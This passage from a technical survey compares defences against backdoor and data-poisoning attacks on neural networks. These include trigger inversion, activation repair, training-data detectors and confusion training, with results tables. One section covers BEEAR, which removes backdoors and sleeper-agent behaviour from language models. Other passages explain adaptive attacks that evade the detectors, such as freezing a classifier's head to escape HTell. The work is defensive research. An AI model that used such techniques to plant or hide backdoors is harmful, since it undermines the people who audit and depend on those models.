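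They checked the assumption by comparing *V_c* with the true shift of triggered images. The two directions agreed well in the last convolutional layer, so PGBD applies the penalty there. The main version also maps the prototypes into the feature space of DINO, a large vision model trained on many more images. This preserves more clean accuracy but leaves a slightly higher ASR.

The experiments used a poisoning rate of 1% for most image datasets and 10% for CIFAR-100. The table averages results over the datasets in each test. NAD is included because the low poisoning rate exposes its weakness.

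| Trigger | ASR before | NAD: ASR | PGBD: ASR | Clean accuracy before | PGBD: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 88.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% | 78.3% | 75.2% |
| Trojan patch | 99.6% | 69.9% | 7.0% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| Blended | 96.1% | 53.9% | 4.9% | 79.4% | 68.9% |
| WaNet | 90.4% | 18.1% | 0.9% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| Sunglasses on faces | 86.2% | 40.4% | 5.0% | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| Masks on faces | 99.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 69.2% | 63.5% |

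The sunglasses and masks are semantic triggers, objects that look natural in a photograph. They vary from image to image, which makes them harder to remove than a fixed patch. NAD scored 0% on masks but also reduced clean accuracy to 28.1%, so the result is not a success.

PGBD reliably reduces the ASR, but it often lowers clean accuracy substantially. With sunglasses as the trigger, clean accuracy fell by almost 22 percentage points. This result still scores 0.86 out of 1 on Amula and colleagues' own summary measure, because the measure averages the proportional fall in ASR with the proportion of accuracy retained. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGBD left an ASR of 14% to 21% and lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points.

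A version that works without a known target class treats each class as the target in turn. This lets it handle an all-to-all attack, where it lowered the ASR from 85.1% to 1.0%. It needs more passes when there are more classes, about 100 on CIFAR-100 compared with 30 on CIFAR-10. Another version derives the direction from a reconstructed trigger, so its results depend on the quality of the reconstruction. It left an ASR of 56.7% with masks.

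### Shifting one input back at inference

All of these methods change the weights, and their experiments mostly report ASR and clean accuracy, not robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images the model labels correctly. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracy. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and corrects each flagged input as it passes through the network.

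FIRE assumes that a trigger shifts the activations of different images by about the same amount in the same direction, in at least one layer. If the defender has clean and triggered versions of the same *N* images, the average shift in a layer *h* is

b = (1/N) Σᵢ [ h(triggered xᵢ) − h(clean xᵢ) ]

The repair subtracts this shift from the activation of a flagged input and lets the remaining layers classify the result:

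h_repaired(x) = h(x) − b

In the two-axis example used for the spectral methods, the trigger moves every image by 6 along the shift axis, so *b* = (6, 0). Subtracting *b* moves a patched image of a plane from (6.4, 1) back to (0.4, 1), where it was before the attacker added the patch. The repair keeps the image's individual features, so it can recover the correct label.

Ahlers and colleagues first tested the assumption with the true trigger and 100 pairs of images. They poisoned 10% of the training set and tested seven attacks on three combinations of network and dataset, for a total of 21 configurations. In 10 of them, repair in the best layer brought robust accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The worst result was on GTSRB, for an attack that uses a different trigger for each image, where robust accuracy reached 84.1% and clean accuracy was 97.5%.

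The best layer to repair depended on the attack. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after repairing a layer at the start, middle or end of a ResNet-18 variant.

| Attack | No repair | After the first layer | Middle | After the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.2% | 93.0% | 78.8% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 3.9% | 13.3% | 89.7% | 60.0% |
| Image-specific trigger | 2.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% | 88.1% |

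Blending adds the same picture to every image, so its effect is already uniform in the first layer. WaNet moves different pixels in each image, and its effect becomes uniform only after several layers. Repairing the features too late is also a problem, because by then the network may have discarded the details that distinguish a plane from a truck.

A real defender usually has no pairs. FIRE then estimates the shift from 100 trusted images and a stream of inputs that a separate detector has flagged:

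b = ½(μ_flagged − μ_clean) + ½(μ_flagged − μ_altered)

The three means are of the flagged inputs, the trusted images, and blurred, colour-altered copies of the flagged inputs. The first difference includes both the trigger's shift and any difference in subject matter, so if most flagged inputs are planes, it partly reflects features of planes. The second difference is between images and altered copies of themselves, so the subject is the same. It relies on blurring and colour changes damaging the trigger more than the object.

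For each flagged input, FIRE updates these estimates and tries the layers in order from the start of the network. It returns the first repaired prediction that differs from the original one. This rule works even when the best layer is unknown, but it may stop too early, at a layer where the repair changes "bird" to another wrong class. If the detector flags a clean image by mistake, any change to a correct prediction also makes it wrong. Ahlers and colleagues found that performance declined gradually as the share of these false alarms rose.

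Accuracy in this setting was well below accuracy with the true trigger. Averaged over the 21 configurations, robust accuracy was about 34% on the first flagged input and 70% on the tenth, compared with a clean accuracy of 91%. By the tenth input, FIRE was more accurate in all 21 configurations than ZIP, which cleans the image itself with a diffusion model. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 seconds. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the border, averaged 52% accuracy, took under 6 milliseconds, and beat FIRE in two configurations.

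FIRE needs a detector and has been tested only on images. A model with several triggers might need several shifts, possibly in different layers. Ahlers and colleagues leave that case for later work.

### Training language models against a uniform drift

A similar regularity appears in language models. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, plotted activations from the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models, with and without the trigger in the prompt. The triggers were two to twelve tokens long and appeared at different positions, but within each model they moved the activations in a fairly consistent direction. Zeng and colleagues call this movement an embedding drift.

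FIRE can estimate the drift because it receives triggered inputs. BEEAR receives none, so it searches for a drift that produces the behaviour the defender wants to prevent. The defender supplies a set of harmful requests *x*. Each request comes with a safe answer *y_s*, such as a refusal, and the start of an unwanted answer, *y_h*, which can be just the word "Sure". Training alternates between two steps.

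**Finding the drift.** With the model's weights fixed, BEEAR searches for one vector δ that, when added to the activations for every request, makes the unwanted answer likely and the safe one unlikely:

δ* = the δ that minimises the average of [ loss(x, δ; y_h) − loss(x, δ; y_s) ]

**Removing its effect.** With δ* fixed, BEEAR changes the weights θ so that the model gives the safe answer despite the drift, and still answers ordinary prompts well:

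θ* = the θ that minimises the average of loss(x, δ*; y_s) + the average loss on ordinary prompts

The defender then searches for a new drift in the updated model and repeats both steps until a measure of general helpfulness stabilises. The defender applies the vector δ to the last five tokens of the prompt because these influence the answer most. The approach resembles adversarial training, but it works on activations, so it avoids searching the huge number of possible trigger phrases.

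For most models, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. They tested eight models with about seven billion parameters each.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Models | ASR with trigger, before | ASR with trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 5 | 82.5–90.8% | 0–9.2% |
| False feedback during preference training | 2 | 95.0–99.2% | 0.8–2.5% |
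| Fine-tuning on unsafe code (sleeper agent) | 1 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

Helpfulness scores rose slightly after BEEAR in every case, but this was partly because the attacks had damaged the models. One model scored 3.62 with the backdoor and 4.23 after BEEAR, while the original model could reach 6.37.

Searching in activation space also made the defence less dependent on the form of the trigger. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a method that searches for a string of 12 tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger had that length and position, the ASR was 6.6% after the string search and 5.0% after BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the ASR was 79.2% after the string search and 8.3% after BEEAR. BEEAR took about six minutes, while the string search took more than 20 hours.

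The sleeper-agent result is weaker evidence than it appears. The defender's examples of unwanted behaviour came from a held-out part of the dataset that the attacker had used, so they closely matched the planted behaviour. The test also had only 17 tasks, and zero failures in 17 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence.

BEEAR's main limitation is that the defender must know roughly what the backdoor does. Zeng and colleagues expect it to work less well if, for example, the attacker makes the model recommend certain web addresses while the defender trains against harmful answers. They did not test an adaptive attack, but suggest that an attacker might evade BEEAR with triggers that move activations along several unrelated paths.

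BEEAR may also find a different drift from the one the trigger causes, because it accepts any shift that makes the model comply. Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor's direction often differs from the direction of the behaviour it produces.

That finding is consistent with BEEAR's low attack success rates. BEEAR retrains the model against a new shift in each round, which may make the model resistant to many shifts, including the one the trigger causes.

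## Reconstructing the trigger in feature space

BEEAR searches for a shift in the activations and trains the model against it. A defender can use a similar search to find out whether a classifier has a backdoor. In trigger inversion, the defender takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to that class. Making the model classify planes, cats and trucks as "bird" normally takes a large change. If an attacker has planted a patch that triggers the "bird" label, a change no larger than the patch is enough. The defender therefore flags any class for which the change is abnormally small. This method requires the finished model and some trusted images, but no training data or triggered inputs.

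### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for this change in the pixels. They describe a trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Stamping the trigger on an image *x* gives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and 0 leaves it alone. For each class *c*, the defender chooses *m* and Δ to minimise

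loss(F(x′), c) + λ|m|

over the trusted images. The loss measures how far the model *F* is from answering *c*, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask values. The algorithm adjusts λ as it runs so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the images to *c*.

The search produces one trigger size per class. As in SCAn, the defender divides each size's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the MAD to get an anomaly index. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Suppose the sizes for nine clean classes are 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120, and the size for "bird" is 16. The median is 97.5, the MAD is 12.5, and the index for "bird" is 4.4. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the size for "bird" were 70, the index would be 1.5 and the defender would miss the backdoor.

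Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In the four models with BadNets patches, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place. In the other two, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the search found a different trigger that was six to eleven times smaller. It still activated the backdoor, so the defender could detect the attack without recovering the original pattern. Briefly training each model on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed trigger lowered the ASR to 6.7% or less.

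*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, suggests that gradient-based searches find triggers more easily because a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs.

### When the trigger is not a small patch

Large triggers weaken the contrast between classes, as in the invented example. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting a white square once it was larger than 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image. Having several target classes causes a similar problem, as it does for SCAn. On the same dataset, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own trigger.

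A more basic problem is that some triggers can't be described by a single mask and pattern. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but the resulting change in each pixel depends on the picture. A photographic filter likewise changes every pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour. The search may therefore find no small trigger for the target class even though the backdoor works reliably.

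*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse sometimes reconstructs a nearly perfect trigger for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, one such trigger looked like a plane. The search can also get stuck in a poor solution and miss the patches it was designed to find.

Searching for a trigger in representation space avoids the need for a fixed pixel pattern, because different pixel changes can produce similar activations in a later layer. *TIJO* (2023) applies this approach to models that answer questions about pictures. Triggers reconstructed in the features of the model's object detector activated purely visual backdoors almost every time, but reconstructing image patches was much harder. When the backdoor also required a trigger word, the feature-space triggers' average success rate ranged from below 30% to above 90%, depending on the model.

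However, representation space has no natural equivalent of a small patch. If the defender replaces a plane's entire representation with a bird's, any classifier will classify the plane as a bird. The search therefore needs a constraint that distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary class.

### FeatureRE and the backdoor hyperplane

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which gets this constraint from the way a trigger overrides the rest of the image. If a patch always makes the model answer "bird", it must set a few features to particular values, and those values must produce that answer whatever the other features are. In the two-axis example used for the spectral methods, triggered images lie near the line where the shift coordinate is 6, and their position along the natural axis does not matter. In a network with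 many features, the equivalent of this line is a hyperplane.

Let *A* be the layers up to the last convolutional layer, *B* the remaining layers, and *a* = *A*(*x*) the features of a clean image. FeatureRE searches for a mask *m* that selects features and a small neural network *G* that adds a possible trigger to an image. It minimises

loss( B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), c ), where t = the mean of m ⊙ A(G(x)) over the trusted images

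The formula overwrites the selected features with their average values in triggered images and leaves the others as they were. Three constraints keep the solution from becoming an ordinary bird:

- *G* may change the image only slightly, as measured by mean squared error.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values in all triggered images.
- The mask may select at most about 5% of the features.

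FeatureRE flags class *c* if overwriting the features makes the model classify more than 80% of images as *c*. This rule doesn't compare classes with one another, so it can still work when every class is a target. In a test with 10 all-to-all models and 10 clean ones, FeatureRE classified 90% of the models correctly.

In the main experiments, the defender had ten trusted images per class. The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each trigger. K-arm builds on Neural Cleanse's pixel search, while ABS stimulates individual neurons to find suspicious ones.

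| Trigger | K-arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Photographic filter | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| WaNet warping | 73% | 78% | 93% |
| Input-dependent pattern | 55% | 58% | 95% |

Guessing would score 50%, so K-arm's result on filters means it found none of the backdoored models. FeatureRE has no advantage on the simple patch, but its accuracy hardly falls when the trigger is not a fixed pixel pattern. The defender can also repair a flagged model by reversing the sign of the selected features. Averaged over five settings, this lowered the ASR from 96.8% to 0.3% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

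An attacker who controls training can weaken the assumption behind FeatureRE. Wang and colleagues added a penalty that made the model's response to the backdoor features depend on the other features too. This reduced FeatureRE's accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also reduced the model's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%.

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in feature-space inversion, which relies too heavily on backdoor features that stand out from clean ones. Their detector also perturbs the model's weights to increase its errors, which activates the backdoor and makes backdoored models easier to tell from clean ones.

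### UNICORN and transformed inputs

UNICORN, from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but lets the defender search for the space in which they apply. A filter that changes every pixel may be a small, fixed change after a suitable transformation φ of the image. The triggered image is then

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t )

For an ordinary patch, φ leaves the image unchanged and this becomes the Neural Cleanse formula. Otherwise, UNICORN learns φ and its inverse as two neural networks, *P* and *Q*, while it searches for *m* and *t*. It makes the model answer *c* on the triggered image under these constraints:

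- Applying *P* and then *Q* must almost restore the original image.
- The mask may cover at most about 10% of the transformed input.
- The triggered image must look similar to the original.
- A small set of internal features must carry the backdoor without help from the others.

To enforce the last constraint, UNICORN takes about 10% of the features from a triggered image and the rest from an unrelated clean image. If *h* is the part of the network before the split, *g* the part after it and *m′* the feature mask, it minimises

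loss( g(m′ ⊙ h(x′) + (1 − m′) ⊙ h(another image)), c ) + |m′|

If the model still predicts "bird" when most of the features come from a truck, the selected features probably carry the backdoor. Without this constraint, the search tends to find general distortions that have little to do with the backdoor. Removing the constraint lowered the average ASR of the reconstructed triggers from 94% to about 65% on one network.

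With ten trusted images per class, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.6% across eight attacks and nine network architectures. A search can also find effective triggers in clean models, so this rate doesn't measure detection. Wang and colleagues tested detection separately, on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | UNICORN |
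|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patterns | 95.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Filters | 52.5% | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| Warping | 67.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

UNICORN fixes the failures on filters and warping, but these results do not show that it detects more backdoored models than FeatureRE. In separate tests on WaNet, each method found 18 of 20 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones.

### Inverting the backdoor in activation space

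A detector from Pennsylvania State University needs neither a transformation network nor a mask. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) reports that the detector works without the training set and compares favourably with published defences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) described what appears to be the same detector in more detail in *CEPA*.

CEPA allows each trusted image *x* its own pixel change δₓ, but looks for changes that all have the same effect *μ* on an internal layer *f*. For each possible target class *c*, it minimises the average over the trusted images of

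−log p_c(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

where *p_c* is the model's probability for class *c*. The first term pushes the images towards *c*, and the second penalises differences between their internal shifts. CEPA alternates between adjusting the pixel changes and setting *μ* to the average shift. The pixel changes start at zero, which helps to keep them small.

CEPA then examines the length of *μ* and the ratio σ/‖*μ*‖, where σ is the spread of the individual shifts around *μ*. A backdoor should give an unusually long *μ* and a low ratio. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pixel change, whereas CEPA looks for one that also causes a large, consistent change inside the network. Ordinary adversarial changes can also push images into a class, but there is no reason to expect their internal effects to be consistent across images.

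Li and colleagues used ten trusted images per class on CIFAR-10. The table gives anomaly scores based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), with 2 as the usual threshold.

| Model | Layer 5: length of *μ* | Layer 5: ratio | Layer 13: length of *μ* | Layer 13: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 27.47 | 2.54 | 9.13 | 3.58 |
| WaNet | 7.11 | 4.12 | 4.10 | 2.72 |
| Faint chessboard | 7.48 | 5.72 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
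| Blended | 7.25 | 2.25 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.02 |

Layer 5 separates all four attacks from the clean model, but the defender may not know which layer to use. Li and colleagues suggest testing several layers and raising an alarm if any score reaches 2. That rule would flag the clean model, which scores 2.02 at layer 13. The experiment also has only one model per row, so it cannot establish a false alarm rate.

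In an adaptive attack, Li and colleagues trained a model to make the trigger's internal effect vary between images. CEPA still gave the target class a score of 46.36. But the attack changed the penultimate layer and CEPA searched layer 5, so the result does not show how well CEPA withstands an attack on the layer it searches.

### Probing the head with random vectors

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, a detector that skips the search. HTell examines only the classifier's head, the final layer or layers that turn a representation into class scores.

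The head classifies a patched plane as a "bird" only if δ, the shift that the patch causes in the representation, raises the "bird" score above the "plane" score. Yu and colleagues argue that δ is initially almost perpendicular to the head's weights for "bird", so training has to strengthen those weights, turn them towards δ or raise the constant that the head adds to the "bird" score. These changes also enlarge the region of feature space that the head labels "bird", so more random points fall inside it.

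The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Run a small batch of random noise images through the network to find the approximate range of its representations.
2. Draw random vectors from a uniform or Gaussian distribution that suits this range.
3. Feed them directly to the head and average the probability it gives each class.
4. Flag the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold, and treat that class as the target.

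HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model. Yu and colleagues also retested the older methods on a smaller collection. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models detected, the share of clean models flagged, and the average time per model.

| Dataset | Classes | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
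| MNIST | 10 | 100%, 0%, 231 s | 75%, 0%, 282 s | 100%, 0%, 1.3 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 53%, 18%, 377 s | 28%, 12%, 355 s | 98%, 4%, 8.5 ms |
| GTSRB | 43 | 54%, 13%, 70 min | 39%, 12%, 45 min | 99%, 1%, 13 ms |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 61%, 16%, over 24 h | 69%, 16%, 14 h | 99%, 0%, 15 ms |

In a new test, FeatureRE detected 44% of the backdoored models overall, compared with 92 of 100 in its original main experiments. The size of the gap is uncertain because the new test covers more attacks and architectures and comes from a competing method's developers.

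HTell needs no images, but the defender must choose a distribution and a threshold for each architecture. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to make these choices. A defender with an unusual network would have to repeat some of that work, and the 12.69 milliseconds do not include the time it takes.

Clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not enlarge the region of a single class. A variant for these attacks compares the average probabilities of all classes with those of known clean models. It detected 86 of 88 models with clean-label backdoors and 693 of 700 with all-to-all backdoors, but it cannot identify the target class.

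An attacker can evade HTell by training a clean model, freezing its head and planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. This cut detection to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Feeding the random vectors into the network one block earlier restored detection to about 90%. An attacker who knows this could presumably freeze that block as well.

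### Many classes and hidden classes

Inversion is slow because the defender has to repeat the search for every class. Wang and colleagues measured 14.6 seconds per class for Neural Cleanse on a face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 people. Larger face models could take up to 17 days. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3. CEPA took about two hours on CIFAR-10, six times as long as training the model, and about 40 hours on CIFAR-100 with two trusted images per class.

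Searching for source-specific triggers such as TaCT takes even more computation. A trigger that works only on images of planes may not show up in a search over all images, so the defender has to test each pair of source and target classes. The number of pairs grows from 90 with ten classes to 999,000 with 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues point out that UNICORN may have to train two transformation networks for every pair.

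Even an unlimited search for a trigger can miss an attack that has none. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) describe such an attack in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The attacker takes images of a class missing from the classifier's list, labels them as a known class and adds them to the training data. An access-control system trained on such data could learn to treat an unknown kind of intruder as authorised. The attack falls outside the usual definition of a backdoor, but like a backdoor it leaves a hidden behaviour that ordinary accuracy tests miss.

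Yang and colleagues hid one CIFAR-10 class at a time by relabelling all its training images as one of the other nine. The models assigned 93.4% of new images from the hidden class to the chosen class, and their accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of only 0.60. If the hidden class is "cat" and the attacker labels cats as "bird", the attack doesn't require a small patch that turns a truck into a bird. The trusted images come only from the known classes, so they contain no cats either.

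Their own detector, LC-CSO, searches for an input that the model classifies confidently although its features do not resemble any known class. It first uses 30 trusted images per class to learn which features matter for each class *k*, and averages them into a vector *μ_k*. It then starts from random inputs *z* and minimises

C(z) + βH(z), where C(z) = the average over k of max(0, cos(f(z), μ_k))

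*C* measures how closely the features *f*(*z*) point in the same direction as those of known classes. The entropy *H* is high when the model's output probability is spread across several classes. LC-CSO runs the search 64 times, keeps the low-entropy results, and flags the model if the lowest *C* among them is below a threshold.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | LC-CSO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
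| Ten classes of Tiny-ImageNet | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The table gives AUROC, based on 90 attacked and ten clean models per dataset. Yang and colleagues counted an attacked model as detected only if the method also named the right target class, which helps explain how a score can fall below 0.5. Ten clean models are too few to estimate a low false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed inputs often showed features the model had learned, such as the crossed body and wings of a plane or the triangular sails of a ship.

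## Direct comparisons of the training-data detectors

A defender with the suspect training data can use Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn or SPECTRE. Their developers tested them on different attacks, networks and poisoning rates, so the published figures do not show which works best. Qi and colleagues ran all four on the same poisoned datasets in the paper that named the latent separability assumption.

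### Four detectors on the same data

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20, a small residual network. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. Qi and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and averaged the results.

The six attacks were BadNets, Blended, TaCT, ISSBA, Dynamic and CL. ISSBA and Dynamic use a neural network to generate a different trigger for each image. CL is a clean-label attack that makes target-class images harder to recognise before adding a patch. Each cell of the table gives the elimination rate, followed by the ASR after retraining on the cleaned data.

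| Attack | ASR without a defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0%, 1.3% | 100%, 1.1% | 99.1%, 1.0% | 100%, 0.8% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 53.8%, 58.6% | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 87.8% | 96.4%, 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5%, 1.1% | 0%, 95.3% | 91.8%, 0.9% | 100%, 1.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8%, 72.4% | 30.6%, 69.7% | 62.9%, 46.3% | 99.8%, 7.7% |
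| CL | 93.6% | 94.4%, 40.8% | 33.3%, 62.2% | 66.7%, 32.9% | 100%, 1.6% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9%, 96.4% | 33.1%, 65.2% | 100%, 0.5% | 100%, 1.7% |

SPECTRE stopped every attack and removed only 0.2% of the clean images. Each of the other detectors failed against at least three attacks.

Much of Activation Clustering's poor performance comes from the low poisoning rate, since k-means tends to miss small groups. With 300 poisoned images instead of 150, its elimination rate for Blended rose from 0% to 85.3%, and SCAn's rose from 0% to 94.7%. Activation Clustering still found none of the ISSBA images.

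Some of the averages probably combine complete successes with complete failures. Activation Clustering removed 33.3% of the CL images, as it would if it removed all of them in one run and none in two others. The ASR of 62.2% is consistent with this, since two runs near 93.6% and one near zero average about 62%.

The elimination rate poorly predicted the ASR after retraining. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned images for both ISSBA and TaCT, leaving about 55 in each case, but the ASR after retraining was 1.1% for ISSBA and 96.4% for TaCT. TaCT needs very few poisoned images; in a separate test, 50 were enough for an ASR of 93.9%. Removing 94.4% of the poisoned CL images left about eight on average, and the ASR was still 40.8%.

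Two choices in the experiment favour the detectors. Qi and colleagues trained one model with data augmentation and one without, then reported whichever gave the better defence, though a real defender would not know which to use. They also used the true number of poisoned images to set how many images Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE delete.

### Attacks that suppress the separation

Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, for an attacker who can only contribute training data. Both attacks make the network combine the trigger with the rest of the image instead of relying on the trigger alone. This weakens the two proposed causes of latent separability, the overpowering trigger signal and the separate shortcut.

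| Attack | ASR without a defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3%, 62.0% | 0%, 76.0% | 0%, 78.2% | 6.9%, 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0%, 93.1% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 94.8% |

All four detectors failed against both attacks. Qi and colleagues used the unusual patches from Adaptive-Patch in an ordinary attack to check that the patches had not caused the failures. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images in that attack, and SCAn removed 92.0%.

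They also measured the separation directly with silhouette scores, using the true clean and poisoned groups instead of the halves that k-means finds. The ordinary attacks scored from 0.26 (Blended) to 0.47 (BadNets). Adaptive-Blend scored 0.11 and Adaptive-Patch 0.09, so their clean and poisoned groups overlapped much more.

The silhouette score does not predict how well a particular detector will work. ISSBA scored 0.39 and TaCT 0.29, yet Activation Clustering removed a third of the TaCT images and none of the ISSBA ones.

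The adaptive attacks also have limits. Adaptive-Blend has a lower ASR than Blended (76.5% compared with 89.0%). Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images approached 1,000, because the repeated trigger pattern left a stronger statistical signal. With only 50 poisoned images, Adaptive-Blend was hard to detect but had an ASR of 18.1%, so the attacker has a fairly narrow range of poisoned-image counts to work with.

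The attacks also left some difference between the two groups, which could still be detected by fitting a linear boundary with labels. A better detector might be able to use that difference, but a defender does not have those labels.

SPECTRE did not outperform the other detectors on every dataset. On GTSRB, it removed all the poisoned images in the BadNets attack but none in the Blended, Dynamic or TaCT attacks. Spectral Signatures removed 71% to 98% of the poisoned images in those three attacks, but also removed almost 18% of the clean data. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all the poisoned images in two ordinary attacks, while Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none.

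### Confusion training

All four detectors train a network in the ordinary way and hope that a separation appears. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders should create the separation themselves, because the attacker loses control once the data has been handed over. Let *Q(A)* be the best elimination rate a defender can reach with training procedure *A*, for a given limit on the sacrifice rate. Then

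max over A of Q(A) ≥ Q(ordinary training)

This is true simply because ordinary training is one of the available procedures. It does not tell the defender which procedure is better.

Their own proposal is confusion training. It tries to make a network forget what birds look like while it continues to learn that the patch means "bird". The defender needs a trusted set and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
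2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One contains suspect images with their given labels, and the other contains trusted images with random wrong labels.
3. Draw new wrong labels at every step, so that the network cannot memorise them.
4. Discard the suspect images with the highest loss and repeat the training on the rest, which should contain a growing share of poison.
5. Flag the images in the original dataset whose given label the final network still predicts.

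The loss in step 2 is

[ loss(suspect images, given labels) + (λ − 1) loss(trusted images, wrong labels) ] / λ

with λ above 2, so the wrong labels carry more weight. A trusted photograph of a bird might be labelled "truck" at one step and "cat" at the next, which breaks the link between wings and "bird". The trusted images contain no patch, so the link between the patch and "bird" survives. The final network should misclassify real birds but still assign patched planes to "bird".

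Because the wrong labels never include the true one, the network is less accurate than random guessing on clean images and so flags fewer of them.

Confusion training still relies partly on latent separability. To avoid deleting images from unpoisoned classes, it first uses a Gaussian mixture model to look for suspicious classes, much as SCAn does, and deletes images only from those.

Qi and colleagues compared confusion training with 14 other defences, including the four detectors above, using a ResNet-18 and 2,000 trusted images. The table gives elimination rates for the three attacks designed to reduce latent separation.

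| Dataset | Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 25.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 51.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| GTSRB | TaCT | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Patch | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |
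| GTSRB | Adaptive-Blend | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

Confusion training removed at least 94% of the poisoned images and at most 3.5% of the clean ones in all 20 combinations of attack and dataset in the main tests. After retraining, the attack success rate was always below 5%.

SPECTRE also did much better in the table's ResNet-18 results than it had with a ResNet-20. With the ResNet-20, it had removed 6.9% of the Adaptive-Blend images on CIFAR-10 and none of the Adaptive-Patch ones. With the ResNet-18, it removed most of both and lowered the ASR to 3.9% and 1.1%, respectively. The ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters, compared with 270,000 for the ResNet-20, and Qi and colleagues saw a much stronger separation in its representations. Size alone cannot explain the improvement, because SPECTRE had also failed on VGG-16, which is another large network. SCAn did worse with the larger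 ResNet, removing none of the TaCT images on CIFAR-10 after removing all of them with the smaller one.

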